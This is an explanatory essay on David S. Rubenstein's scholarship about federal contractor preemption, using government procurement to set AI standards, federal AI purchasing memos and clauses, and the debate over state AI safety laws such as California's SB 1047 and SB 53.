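# David S. Rubenstein on AI Federalism and Government Procurement of AI

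## Rubenstein's career and the legal rules behind his arguments

David S. Rubenstein is an American scholar of constitutional and administrative law who studies how U.S. public institutions divide power over artificial intelligence. He has taught at the University of Kansas since August 2026. He starts with who should write the rules for AI, while much of the policy debate concerns what those rules should be. The rules could come from Congress, the president, a federal agency, a state legislature, a court or, by default, the company that builds the system. *Federalism & Algorithms*, a 2025 article in the *Arizona Law Review*, explains why he thinks "who decides?" may matter more than any other question about AI policy. The choice of institution affects whose interests count, how openly officials deliberate and how quickly they can act or change course.

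He practised law for a decade before he began teaching. According to the CV posted by the University of Kansas School of Law, he spent five years in commercial litigation at the law firm King & Spalding, then three in the federal prosecutor's office in Manhattan, where he specialised in immigration matters. He then clerked for two federal judges, the second of whom was Sonia Sotomayor, then on the federal appeals court in New York and now on the Supreme Court. After two years as a visitor at Hofstra University, he joined Washburn University in Topeka, Kansas, in 2010 and stayed until 2026.

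In the summer of 2023, Rubenstein talked with congressional staff about how the federal government buys AI. In February 2025, he testified to the Kansas legislature about the risks chatbots pose to health and child safety. He has also served since 2025 on the committee that advises the Kansas courts on AI.

### From immigration and federal contractors to AI

Rubenstein's early articles deal with preemption, the displacement of state law by valid federal law. In *Delegating Supremacy?* (2012) he challenged the power of federal agencies to displace state law on their own. He also wrote a series of articles, several with the legal scholar Pratheepan Gulasekaram, on immigration, an area where the states and the federal government had fought over authority for years. Private immigration detention involves both subjects, because companies under federal contract hold most detained migrants. When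 California moved to inspect and then ban their facilities, courts had to decide whether a federal contract exempted a company from state regulation.

Rubenstein (2020), in *Supremacy, Inc.*, developed a general theory from that dispute. According to figures he cites, the federal government had about two million employees and more than 3.5 million contract workers by 2015. Contractors mostly escape the legal controls on officials because the Constitution, the Administrative Procedure Act and the Freedom of Information Act generally bind government bodies, not private firms. Yet these firms claim the federal government's constitutional protection when a state tries to regulate them, and Rubenstein objects to this inconsistency. His other main example is student loans. Private companies service more than $1 trillion of federal student debt. The Education Department's own inspector general found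 systemic wrongdoing among them, but the department seldom punished it. Several states then passed their own laws to police these companies.

Rubenstein identifies three ways a federal contract can override a state law. Congress can pass a statute that gives preemptive force to the terms of federal contracts. An agency can do the same by regulation. Judges can also do it without a statute or regulation, as the Supreme Court did in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). A Marine pilot had drowned after a helicopter crash, and his father argued that under state law the escape hatch should have opened inward. The military's contract required a hatch that opened outward. The Court held that federal interests could displace the state claim if the government had approved precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier had warned of the dangers it knew about.

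Defenders of the first route reply that the statute displaces state law and the contract only fills in the details. The Supreme Court took that view in 2017, in a case on health insurance for federal employees. Rubenstein answers that without the contract there would be no conflict. The defenders seem to have the stronger argument where Congress wrote such a clause, since legislators at least voted on it. His objection is stronger against *Boyle*, where Congress had passed no such clause. He would require federal law itself to create the conflict and would let states regulate contractors unless Congress decided otherwise. He concedes that states might overregulate and obstruct federal programmes, but Congress could still stop them by passing a law.

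The Supreme Court has since moved partway towards Rubenstein's position. In 2016 a Taliban operative who worked for a military contractor's subcontractor blew himself up at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan, and a wounded soldier sued the contractor for negligent supervision. In *Hencely v. Fluor Corp.* (2026), the Court held by six votes to three that federal law did not block the suit, because the government had neither ordered nor authorised the conduct at issue. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that any federal restriction said to conflict with state law must come from the Constitution or a valid statute. Rubenstein had wanted *Boyle* overruled, but the majority kept it, so a contractor still has a defence when it did exactly what the government told it to do.

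Rubenstein (2026), in *Within Bounds*, explains that states can generally apply ordinary wage, safety, licensing and consumer laws to federal contractors on the same terms as to other firms. But federal appeals courts struck down California's outright ban on private immigration detention in 2022 and New Jersey's ban on detention contracts in 2025. Rubenstein criticizes the court in the New Jersey case for examining legislators' motives, and argues that Congress, not the courts, should override such laws. These cases are the hardest for his position, however, because when the federal government is the only buyer of a service, a ban worded to cover every customer affects only the federal government.

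In 2020, the same year as *Supremacy, Inc.*, Rubenstein published *State Regulation of Federal Contractors*, which covers narrower questions, including whether states may license federal contractors and whether a contract can save a state law from preemption. AI made the contractor problem worse, because a software vendor may settle policy while building the product, whereas a detention company carries out a policy that officials have at least written down. In *Federal Procurement of Artificial Intelligence*, a December 2020 report for the Roosevelt Institute, Rubenstein argued that a government buying AI often buys the policy choices of the people who designed it. He developed his remedy, using federal purchasing rules to set standards for AI, in *Acquiring Ethical AI* (*Florida Law Review*, volume 73, 2021).

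### Why he treats design as policymaking

In all of his AI articles, Rubenstein starts from the premise that an AI system embodies human decisions about values. He traces these decisions through the life of a product. Developers choose which problem to work on. Engineers select the training data, which may carry historical patterns into the system. Product teams define success, trade accuracy against fairness and judge when the system is safe enough to release. After release, somebody decides what to monitor and how to respond to the results. Users see almost none of this and may think the output is a neutral calculation.

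A hypothetical example shows why error rates are a matter of policy. Suppose a state buys software to spot fraud among 100,000 unemployment claims, of which 2,000 are fraudulent. On a cautious setting, the software flags 1,200 fraudulent claims and 980 honest ones. On an aggressive setting, it flags 1,800 fraudulent claims and 9,800 honest ones. The aggressive setting catches 600 more frauds but delays payment to 8,820 more honest people, or about fifteen for each extra fraud. Engineering skill can't determine whether catching those frauds justifies the delays, so if the vendor ships the software on the aggressive setting and no official asks about it, the vendor has made a welfare policy decision.

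Rubenstein (2022), in *Retooling the Acquisition Gateway for Responsible AI*, connects this to an old rule that the government may not outsource "inherently governmental functions". He admits that the rule is vague and permissive, but argues that it could, and perhaps should, keep agencies from handing value-laden choices to vendors.

Rubenstein's premise that AI systems embody values is strongest where a system sorts people for benefits, jobs, loans or punishment, because a design choice there works like a rule of eligibility. It is weaker for a general-purpose chatbot, where the customer's instructions settle much of what the system does and responsibility is spread more widely. Rubenstein's wording allows for this, since he counts the choices of deployers and users as well as developers. One might object that every product embodies values. A car designer also trades safety against price,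 and nobody calls the designer a legislator. Even so, Rubenstein's practical conclusion holds that if human choices shape these systems, lawmakers can regulate those choices without first understanding every internal calculation.

### Whether existing law is enough

Opponents of new AI laws often say that existing laws are enough. Fraud and hiring discrimination, for example, are illegal whether or not people use a computer to commit them. Judge Frank Easterbrook made the classic version of this argument in 1996, when he doubted that the internet needed its own body of law. Rubenstein accepts that most existing law can stay as it is, but he sees three gaps.

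When an AI system causes harm, the fault may lie with the developer, the company that deployed it or the person who used it, and courts have not settled how to divide liability among them. Many laws also require proof that someone acted knowingly or on purpose, while much of the harm from AI is unintended. Even experts may be unable to explain a system's output, and companies usually keep their code, data and internal tests secret, so an injured person may never learn that an algorithm was involved, let alone prove that it was at fault. AI can also increase the scale of harm, since a biased lending system can affect millions of people before anyone notices, while a prejudiced loan officer harms applicants one at a time.

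He overstates the point about intent when he writes that "most laws" require it. Ordinary negligence and strict liability for defective products do not, and federal employment law can apply to a hiring practice that disproportionately excludes one group even if nobody meant it to. Scale can also help investigators, who can run a thousand test applications through one lending model more easily than they can work out what a thousand loan officers were thinking. But they need access to the model, so secrecy is his best argument, because a right to sue is of little use to someone who cannot find out what happened. The slowness of courts also supports him, since they may eventually fit old rules to AI, but only case by case over years, and a legislature may reasonably want an answer sooner.

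Rubenstein also accuses industry groups of inconsistency because they say that existing law covers AI, then go to court when an agency tries to apply it. This may well be a fair description of their lobbying, but it is less conclusive as a logical objection, because a trade group can consistently hold that judges should apply old law to AI and that agencies have no authority to expand that law. Rubenstein's argument that some regulation enables a technology is stronger. For example, a state whose traffic code requires a human driver has to change the code before a driverless car can operate there.

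### How federal law displaces state law

To see how the legal rules work, suppose a state passes a Hiring Algorithms Act. The act requires any employer that uses AI to screen job applicants in the state to test the software every year for whether it rejects one race or sex more often than another, and to publish the results.

The state needs no permission from Washington to do this, because states hold a general authority, known as the police power, to protect the health, safety and welfare of their residents. Congress has only the powers listed in the Constitution, but they are broad enough to cover most national business. Under the Supremacy Clause, a valid federal law prevails over a conflicting state law.

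Congress could displace the hiring act most plainly through express preemption, by passing a statute that explicitly bars states from requiring tests of hiring software. Courts would still have to decide how far that clause reaches. Hjelmaas describes a recent example, *Monsanto v. Durnell*, in *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings*. In June 2026 the Supreme Court held that a clause in the federal pesticide statute barred state lawsuits over a missing cancer warning, because the Environmental Protection Agency had approved the label without one.

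Preemption can also be implied. If a federal statute forbade employers to record an applicant's race, no employer could obey it and also run the state's test, so the federal statute would preempt the state requirement. State law can also conflict less directly, by frustrating a federal purpose. Congress might set up a confidential testing programme to encourage employers to look honestly for bias, and a court might find that compulsory publication defeats that purpose. Courts also sometimes infer that federal regulation of a subject is so thorough that it leaves no room for the states. Congress can instead set a national minimum that states may exceed.

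Where the federal statute is unclear, courts may apply a presumption against preemption and uphold the state law unless Congress plainly meant to displace it. Rubenstein warns states against relying on this presumption. In 2008 the Supreme Court said it starts with the presumption even when a statute contains an express preemption clause, but in 2016 it said it does not use the presumption in such cases. The presumption also tends to carry more weight in areas that states have traditionally regulated. There is a decent argument that the hiring act falls in such an area, because it regulates employment, but that is harder to argue for a state safety law covering the most powerful AI models.

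All of this assumes that a federal law competes with the state law. A bill that dies in the Senate does not displace state law, and neither does a president's stated wish for a single national policy. The federal government's power over the hiring act depends on the form in which it acts.

| Federal action | Who makes it | Does it bind private employers? | Can it displace the hiring act? |
|---|---|---|---|
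| Statute | Congress, with the president's signature or over a veto | Yes | Yes |
| Agency rule | An agency, using power that Congress gave it | Yes | Yes, if the agency stays within that power |
| Guidance | An agency, usually with little formal procedure | No | No |
| Executive order | The president | Generally not, unless a statute or the Constitution supplies the authority | Generally not |

If the Labor Department disliked the act, it could publish guidance advising employers to keep their test results private, but employers could ignore the advice, so it would not conflict with the state's demand. The AI Risk Management Framework, a set of voluntary recommendations from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, has the same limit. To displace the act, the department would need to issue a binding rule, and a court could find that Congress had not given it the authority to do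 so. Rubenstein stresses that an agency cannot avoid the legal risks of a binding rule by issuing mere advice and then claim that the advice overrides state law.

Executive orders direct the executive branch, but they confuse people most because they look like laws and get similar news coverage. The president could order the Labor Department to start writing a rule, but the state's act would remain in force until a valid rule took effect. A president can also easily revoke an earlier president's order, as President Trump did with President Biden's main AI order on the first day of his second term.

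A federal contract is none of these four things, which is why Rubenstein finds *Boyle* so troubling. For example, a company might recruit airport screeners for the federal government under a contract that names the hiring software and forbids disclosure of its test results. The company could argue from *Boyle* that it need not publish the results, even though Congress never considered the question and no agency wrote a rule on it. After *Hencely*, that argument would be far weaker if the contract did not mention disclosure.

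## Using federal purchasing to set standards for AI

A federal contract can protect a supplier from state law, but officials can also use it to set standards for the supplier that no statute requires. Rubenstein's first proposal for governing AI relied on that power.

Agencies buy much of their AI because they can't build enough themselves. Rubenstein's *The Outsourcing of Algorithmic Governance* traces the shortage of skill to the 1990s, when both parties wanted a smaller, more businesslike government. Decades of hiring caps and freezes followed. Federal research spending fell over the same period, so private investors paid for most new computing technology and kept the rights to it. At the hearing recorded in the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Governing AI Through Acquisition and Procurement* (2024), Senator Gary Peters said that agencies had bought more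 than half of their AI tools from commercial vendors by September 2023.

An agency that buys AI from this lightly regulated market also adopts its vendor's policy choices, so Rubenstein wants purchasing rules to act as a "checkpoint and catalyst". Officials could reject a bad system before it harmed anyone, whereas a lawsuit comes after the harm. Vendors who wanted federal money would also have a reason to make their systems fairer and easier to explain. Companies sell much the same technology to private customers, so these improvements could spread beyond government.

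Federal purchasing already serves goals other than a low price. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main rulebook for federal contracts, agencies planning a building must follow green-energy principles, and companies that break equal employment rules cannot win contracts. In his 2020 report for the Roosevelt Institute, Rubenstein points out that contracting officers may weigh the fairness or transparency of an AI system in the same way. Few did so, and he wanted the law to require it.

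### One purchase from start to finish

Suppose a federal agency that receives 200,000 disability claims a year wants software to recommend which ones to grant.

Rubenstein proposes that a central office publish a yearly inventory of federal AI systems, with exceptions for national security, so that an agency can find out what others already use before it buys anything. The entry for a benefits tool would name each vendor and state what the government paid it. It would also describe the training data, any tests for bias, who can alter the model and whether applicants are told that software assessed them. Vendors would have to supply much of this information, and the agency would have to explain anything it left out. Without an inventory, agencies can repeat each other's mistakes, and the public can't debate systems it doesn't know about.

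The agency would then have a team of purchasing staff, engineers, lawyers, ethicists and people who know disability benefits assess the risks, and the official in charge would sign the assessment. The team would ask how heavily the agency would depend on the vendor, how it would protect medical records and at what point a person would review the software's recommendation. A reviewer may trust the software too much or ignore it when it is right. The team would also ask whether AI suits the task at all. Rubenstein contrasts detecting a crime with predicting a person's "criminality", which nobody can verify. By the same reasoning, it might be proper to use software to search a file for a diagnosis, but much harder to defend using it to score how likely the applicant is to be faking.

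Even a system with a lower error rate than a person can harm more people if it makes more decisions. A person who makes 100 decisions and gets 20% wrong harms 20 people, while a system that makes 100,000 decisions and gets 10% wrong harms 10,000. (Rubenstein's report mistakenly gives the second figure as 1,000.) He thinks the agency probably shouldn't buy a tool for such a sensitive use if it cannot keep a team in place to oversee it. Critics say that federal purchasing is already too slow. Rubenstein replied in 2022 that some delay is intentional, because officials might otherwise hold these discussions too late or not at all.

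The agency would turn each risk into a question in the solicitation, the document that invites bids, and Rubenstein drafted nine such questions. Vendors would have to describe how they test for discrimination, what weaknesses they know of in their system, and how they would notice it drifting from its purpose. They would also say whether an engineer, a claims officer and a judge could each understand its output, and whether they would let outsiders audit it. The agency could then compare the answers instead of discovering a vendor's limits after signing.

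The questions also matter legally, because an agency may judge bids only on criteria it has announced. Suppose one vendor offers software for $8 million that gets 92% of claims right but gives no reasons, and another offers software for $9.5 million that gets 90% right and explains each recommendation. If the solicitation mentioned only price and accuracy, the agency would have to choose the first, which is cheaper and more accurate. If it also listed the ability to explain recommendations, the agency could choose either.

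Rubenstein writes that "little or nothing" would be lost by making officials consider such criteria. That is true of considering them, but acting on them can add expense and errors. In this example, the explainable software costs $1.5 million more and makes 4,000 more mistakes a year. Giving applicants reasons helps them appeal, which might correct some of those mistakes, but nobody appeals a benefit granted in error. An agency could reasonably decide either way, and Rubenstein lets the weight of each criterion depend on the circumstances.

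### Trade secrets and policy choices

A contracting officer must also find that the winning bidder is "responsible", which ordinarily means it has the money, skill and record of integrity to do the job. Rubenstein would use this check to disqualify any vendor that refused an independent audit. In some cases, he would require the vendor to give up trade secrecy.

When the government buys standard commercial software, it generally gets no right to see how the product works. Even when the vendor shares its secrets, the law or a confidentiality agreement may forbid the agency to pass them on. If an applicant loses her payments because of the benefits tool and challenges the decision in court, the agency may be unable to explain it. That could violate her right to due process, and the agency would have paid for software it could not lawfully use. *Procurement as AI Governance* also concludes that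 governments must settle in the contract what a vendor will disclose.

Vendors can fairly reply that a start-up's secrets may be its most valuable asset. Rubenstein would ask for no more than the agency foreseeably needs, and would protect the secrets auditors see with confidentiality agreements and the federal laws against stealing trade secrets. He admits that some companies may still walk away, in which case he would have the agency find another vendor or reconsider whether to use privately built AI at all. In 2020 he was wary of a general certificate for ethical AI because fixed standards could entrench the biggest companies. By 2022 he was more open to the idea and suggested that the National Institute of Standards and Technology could write standards that contracts would require.

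The vendor can still influence the agency's decisions after the contract is signed. It may replace version 1.0 of the benefits software with version 1.5 between an applicant's denial and her hearing, and unless somebody kept a record, nobody can reconstruct the first decision. Custom-built software gives the agency more control than a standard product, but officials and engineers then settle policy questions while they build it, such as what confidence level the software must reach before it recommends a denial. The vendor could explain the effects of each threshold, but Rubenstein reads the bar on outsourcing inherently governmental functions to mean that an official should choose one.

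The same problem can arise when agencies write rules. A 2026 post on Notice & Comment, the *Yale Journal on Regulation*'s blog, discusses SweetREX, an AI tool that the federal housing department and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau have used in regulatory decisions. The agencies did not develop it entirely in-house. Rulemaking law emphasises transparency, but agencies often buy commercial software quickly and without a serious audit.

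### What federal guidance adopted

Several of Rubenstein's ideas later appeared in federal guidance, but there is no good evidence that they came from him. President Trump signed an order on trustworthy AI in government on 3 December 2020, the day Rubenstein finished his report, and Rubenstein noted how much the two documents had in common. The order already required agencies to list their uses of AI.

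The Biden administration went further in 2024. In their yearly inventories, agencies had to identify the contracts involved and say whether a system could affect people's rights or safety, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A National Guidance Platform for AI Acquisition*. A separate memo on AI purchasing came from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and management.

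The Trump administration replaced that memo in April 2025. In a White House statement (2025), Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, blamed slow adoption on "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes." The replacement, OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), still kept much of the structure that Rubenstein had recommended.

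| Stage | Rubenstein's proposal | OMB's 2025 memo |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | A mixed team writes a risk assessment and an official signs it | A mixed team lists risks and judges whether the use is "high-impact" |
| Solicitation | Vendors answer questions on bias, explanation and audits | For high-impact uses, vendors learn what documents they must provide |
| Selection | Officials weigh ethical criteria and may demand audits and trade-secret waivers | Agencies test products where practicable and look again for new risks |
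| Performance | The agency monitors the system throughout its life | Contracts let agencies test regularly, on data the vendor cannot see |

A tool for deciding disability claims would almost certainly count as high-impact, since it affects access to government services. OMB was more specific than Rubenstein about testing. An agency that runs its own tests must use its own data and keep that data from the vendor, so the vendor can't tune the product to pass. But OMB did not require independent outside audits or trade-secret waivers. It also exempted national security systems and common commercial products with AI built in, such as a word processor that corrects grammar.

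Rubenstein wanted duties fixed in law, but many of OMB's are less strict. Agencies "should" do some things and must do others only "to the greatest extent practicable". A new administration can also easily discard a memo, as happened with the short-lived Biden purchasing memo. Guidance doesn't guarantee good planning either. According to *Buy, Build, or Let the Vendor Decide*, a summary of an April 2026 report by Congress's audit office, some agencies accepted AI that vendors offered even though it met no existing need.

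### The order on "woke" AI

In July 2025 President Trump used federal purchasing to promote a different set of values. His order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government" applies to large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Agencies may buy only models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and to admit uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" bars developers from intentionally encoding partisan or ideological judgments, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

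OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) turned the order into contract terms that December. Vendors must provide their rules on acceptable use, a technical summary of the model, guidance for users and a way to report biased answers. For some uses an agency may want more, including the model's standing instructions, bias test results and any changes made to comply with another government's laws. OMB advises agencies not to demand especially sensitive material such as model weights, the numerical settings that training produces. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract. These requirements lapse in December 2027 unless OMB extends them.

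Hickok (2026) criticises OMB for letting vendors evaluate their own models and for scrutinising existing contracts too weakly. The independent audits Rubenstein insists on would address the first complaint. But his theory gives no grounds for objecting to the use of procurement in this way, because the order rests on his own premise that developers build values into AI and that the government should care which ones it buys. He wrote mostly about discrimination, privacy and accountability, but another administration could use the same purchasing power to enforce opposing standards, for instance if it decided that some attempts to correct discrimination are themselves ideological.

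The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts for many other agencies, then wrote its own AI clause. In March 2026 Jessica Tillipman, who heads procurement law studies at George Washington University, reviewed the first draft in *The GSA's Draft AI Clause Is Governance by Sledgehammer* (Tillipman, 2026). She agreed that it tackled real gaps in transparency, testing and the government's ability to leave a vendor, but said GSA had mixed these protections with politically motivated demands.

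Companies also objected. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those still unhappy with a revised draft in August. They disliked its "unbiased AI principles" and feared it would exclude open-source AI. The version in force since 19 October includes some of the changes industry wanted, according to *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026). *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) explains that the clause gives buyers notice of model changes, access to the replacement model and a chance to test it. That would help with the benefits tool's move from version 1.0 to 1.5. GSA issued the clause as a departure from the normal regulations, and formal rulemaking is still to come.

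This history partly supports Rubenstein's belief that government and industry could compromise because both want trustworthy AI. They bargained, and GSA made concessions. But they fought over what "trustworthy" should mean, whereas Rubenstein had treated trustworthiness as a largely shared goal.

### Tillipman's objection to regulation by contract

In *Military AI Policy by Contract*, Tillipman (2026) criticizes relying on contracts to govern AI more broadly, using the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic as an example. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk, and President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products. Anthropic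 had sued by 10 March, when Tillipman wrote about the dispute.

Its rival OpenAI reached a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the announcement, then changed the terms after a public backlash. Tillipman objects that two parties were privately settling questions about surveillance and warfare, under an agreement that bound nobody else. She thinks Congress and the courts should answer those questions. OpenAI's limits also referred to existing law, which the government would interpret for itself. A supplier that disagreed might have to keep working and seek money long after the disputed use.

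Rubenstein replied "Emphatically, I agree" to critics who said his plan for purchasing rules did too little, and he wrote that it would not prevent further regulation. Tillipman describes private deals, while Rubenstein proposed a public rule that would bind every agency and bidder. Such a rule is open to more scrutiny, and Congress could write it, which addresses much of her objection for civilian purchases such as the benefits tool.

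It answers much less of it for the military. Tillipman notes that the Pentagon reportedly made these deals through special agreements outside the Federal Acquisition Regulation, so changes to that rulebook might not apply to them. Rubenstein also designed his reforms for a government that wanted safeguards from its vendors, but in this case the vendor wanted the safeguards. He recognized this possibility in 2020, when he noted that many technology companies worried about how officials would use AI in policing and war, and allowed that dependence on industry might be good if companies proved more ethical than the government.

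The dispute also bears on Rubenstein's prediction that vendors would "compete for an ethical edge". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees he expected at least one competitor, probably xAI, to offer the Pentagon whatever it wanted. Vendors compete on what the buyer rewards, and in this case the Pentagon was asking for fewer restrictions.

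## Why Rubenstein wants states to regulate AI

Purchasing rules bind only the companies that want to sell to the government. Regulating other companies requires ordinary legislation, and Rubenstein finds in *Federalism & Algorithms* that most of it comes from the states. In 2023 and 2024, Congress considered more than 120 bills on AI and held more than 100 hearings but passed no law regulating AI in the private market. State legislators considered about 700 AI bills in 2024 alone and enacted more than 100.

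The contrast is a little smaller than those totals suggest. Most of the state measures, like the few federal ones that passed, deal with the government's own use of AI, research money, task forces or job training. But states have also regulated private companies. Illinois forbids chatbots to make therapeutic decisions on their own, and New York requires businesses to tell customers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price. Congress did something similar in 2025, when it banned publishing sexual deepfakes of people without their consent, making it a crime.

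Rubenstein expects the gap to last. A bill in Congress has to pass two chambers and usually survive a filibuster in the Senate, whereas in 2024 a single party controlled the governorship and legislature in 40 states. Technology companies also lobby hard in Washington. Industry groups helped defeat national privacy bills for about a decade, despite strong public support, and he thinks AI bills will probably fail too.

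### What fifty legislatures offer

Rubenstein doubts that Congress can write one national AI policy while Americans disagree about what it should achieve. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later advised the Trump White House on AI, has similar doubts, even though he wants Congress to override some state AI laws. In *Be It Enacted*, on his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he wrote that his doubts about the politics had grown because the country is so divided about what AI is and should be.

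Federalism lets people who disagree live under different rules. Suppose two states have ten million residents each. In one, seven million want strict rules for AI in hiring and three million want none, and in the other the numbers are reversed. Any national law will please ten million of the twenty million people. If each state follows its own majority, fourteen million get what they want. But this gain depends on each state's law mainly affecting its own residents, and much of the argument over AI safety laws is about whether it does.

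States can also try different rules at the same time. At least 20 passed laws on political deepfakes before the 2024 elections, while similar bills in Congress failed. Texas's law covered the 30 days before an election, and Colorado's covered the 60 days before a primary and the 90 days before a general election. Most states exempted satire, but Minnesota did not. In 2024 a federal judge blocked a California law partly because it restricted humour. Rubenstein argues that without such laws, people might never learn how far the First Amendment lets governments regulate deepfakes.

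State AI laws are experiments only in a loose sense, because nobody agrees beforehand how to measure the results. Rubenstein points out that national interest groups carry model bills from state to state, and that more than 200 lawmakers from over 45 states have joined one working group on AI policy. He uses this to show that companies won't face fifty unrelated sets of rules. He is probably right, but we can learn less from comparing states when they copy one another.

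His argument that states can correct their laws faster is stronger. A state can amend its own law without waiting for a national majority, as California did in 2024 when it updated a 2019 deepfake law to cover newer AI tools. States also limit what any one decision-maker can do. If a new president drops a safety policy or an industry captures a federal agency, a state can still act. Rubenstein therefore calls American federalism "more resilient to regulatory capture and institutional failure", as quoted in the Center for the Study of Federalism's *Call for State Regulation of AI*. Companies lobby state governments too, but they have to win in more places.

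Rubenstein acknowledges that states won't necessarily regulate AI well, and that those with more money and expertise may protect their residents better than others can. But he argues that where Congress has not acted, states that want to regulate AI should be free to try, because otherwise companies' own choices serve as the country's AI policy.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

His main example is a California bill that failed. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic warned Congress that advanced AI could do grave harm, and hundreds of researchers and industry figures signed a statement comparing the risk to pandemics and nuclear war. By 2024 Congress had turned towards funding research, so people worried about AI safety took their case to the states.

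State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 that February. It covered "frontier" models, the most powerful ones, if they cost more than $100 million to train and used more than a set amount of computing power. An early version would have created a state regulator and required developers to give "reasonable assurance" under oath that their models could not cause mass casualties or $500 million of damage to critical infrastructure. The version that reached the governor required developers to take reasonable care to prevent such harm, made them potentially liable if it occurred, and protected whistleblowers. It did not require developers to get the state's permission to release a model, and it gave private citizens no right to sue.

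OpenAI, Google and other large companies opposed the bill, as did several of California's members of Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He thought it was premature and possibly too narrow, and he wanted more study. But he agreed that California might have to act alone if Congress did not act.

Rubenstein thinks SB 1047 achieved a good deal even though it was defeated. Because it might have become law, its supporters had to explain why California should regulate uncertain dangers now and why ordinary liability law would not be enough. Companies that had welcomed oversight in congressional hearings had to take a position on a specific bill, and several opposed it. He reads their opposition as a sign of what they really wanted. That goes somewhat too far, since a company can sincerely favour federal rules and oppose a state bill, as OpenAI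 said it did. But companies risk little by supporting a federal law that nobody expects to pass, so the fight over SB 1047 tested their commitment better than the hearings had.

The bill's clearest legacy is its replacement, SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after the veto. It was the country's first AI safety law.

| | SB 1047, as vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, as signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
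| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm | Disclose safety practices and report serious incidents |
| Who must comply | Developers of the most expensive models | All frontier developers report incidents; those with over $500 million in yearly revenue also publish a safety framework |
| Liability for causing catastrophic harm | Yes | No new liability |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes |

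SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's legislature had passed a safety bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. The bill required large developers to write plans for preventing catastrophic harm and to report serious safety incidents. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, after legislators agreed to changes that brought it closer to SB 53. The RAISE Act's start date is January 2027.

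This sequence supports Rubenstein's view that states revise their ideas and learn from one another, though they learned mostly about politics. Because SB 1047 never took effect, California learned how much opposition its duty of care would meet but had no evidence of how it would work.

### The case for leaving AI models to Congress

Opponents of state regulation usually begin with the cost. A company that sells one product nationwide may have to track dozens of laws, each with its own definitions and paperwork. Rubenstein cites a source describing an insurer that abandoned an AI tool for assessing applicants because three states' requirements conflicted. Small firms suffer most. If a legal review costs every company $100,000, it takes a tenth of the revenue of a start-up earning $1 million but a negligible share of Google's. A patchwork of laws could therefore entrench the large companies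 that many state legislators want to restrain.

In a 2025 statement to Congress, *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*, Thierer reported that even Governor Jared Polis, who signed Colorado's broad AI law, had asked Congress to override state laws like it. Polis feared that they would "create a complex compliance regime" for everyone who built or used AI.

Rubenstein accepts that these costs are real but says the industry is partly to blame for the patchwork, because it lobbies against national rules and so leaves a gap for states to fill. That is a fair reply to the large companies and trade groups that do the lobbying, but it doesn't address the burden on a ten-person firm that never hired a lobbyist. A better answer for small firms is to exempt them, as SB 53 does by applying its heaviest duties only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Such an exemption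 is harder to justify in a law on hiring or lending, where a small company can also do harm.

In *Congress Should Preempt State AI Safety Legislation* (2024), Ball and Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, made a narrower objection, aimed at SB 1047. They would let states regulate how people use AI, for example in job searches or customer service, and they praise the states as laboratories for such questions. But they want Congress to stop states from regulating how companies develop the models.

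They doubted that California, with a $60 billion deficit and government pay scales, could hire the experts it would need, or that its legislators could weigh national security without access to classified intelligence. But they thought the "most fundamental" problem was representation. A safety rule adds some protection against disaster but slows progress on, say, new medicines, and people differ on how much of one to give up for the other. Most leading AI companies are in California, so a rule there could settle the matter for all Americans, most of whom cannot vote in California. They also rejected the idea that Congress could wait and step in if a state went too far, because companies plan investments years ahead and a bad rule might do lasting damage before Congress acted.

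This objection shows where the example of the two states is weak. If both states have to use a model built under one state's rules, the majority in the other state no longer gets what it wants. Rubenstein concedes in a footnote that the strictest state may set the national standard, in which case the states would be testing something closer to one policy than fifty.

He answered Ball and Rozenshtein in the podcast *David Rubenstein, Dean Ball, and Alan Rozenshtein on AI Federalism* (Ball, Frazier and colleagues, 2024), released on 5 July 2024, almost three months before the veto. Rozenshtein contrasted SB 1047 with California's car emissions rules, which affect carmakers everywhere but reduce smog in Los Angeles. A catastrophic bioweapon, he argued, would threaten California no differently from anywhere else. Rubenstein replied that the state had reason enough to act because the companies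 were in California and the bill addressed damage there.

He also argued that overriding state law is a political choice, and that senators, who represent states, may refuse to make it. He doubted that the public would accept a Congress that left AI safety unregulated and also stopped the states from regulating it. He added that the bill had already started a worldwide debate, which a stalled proposal in Congress would not have done. Rozenshtein replied that if the whole world cared what California did, perhaps Congress should decide.

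Rubenstein disagreed most with Ball and Rozenshtein about what it means when Congress does nothing. Ball and Rozenshtein thought Congress had heard the warnings in 2023 and might have deliberately chosen not to regulate models. "If that's the national consensus, then that's the national consensus," Rozenshtein said of a possible failure to legislate. Rubenstein pointed to privacy, where a national law had wide public support and still failed. Inaction is poor evidence of what the country wants, since a minority of senators can block most bills.

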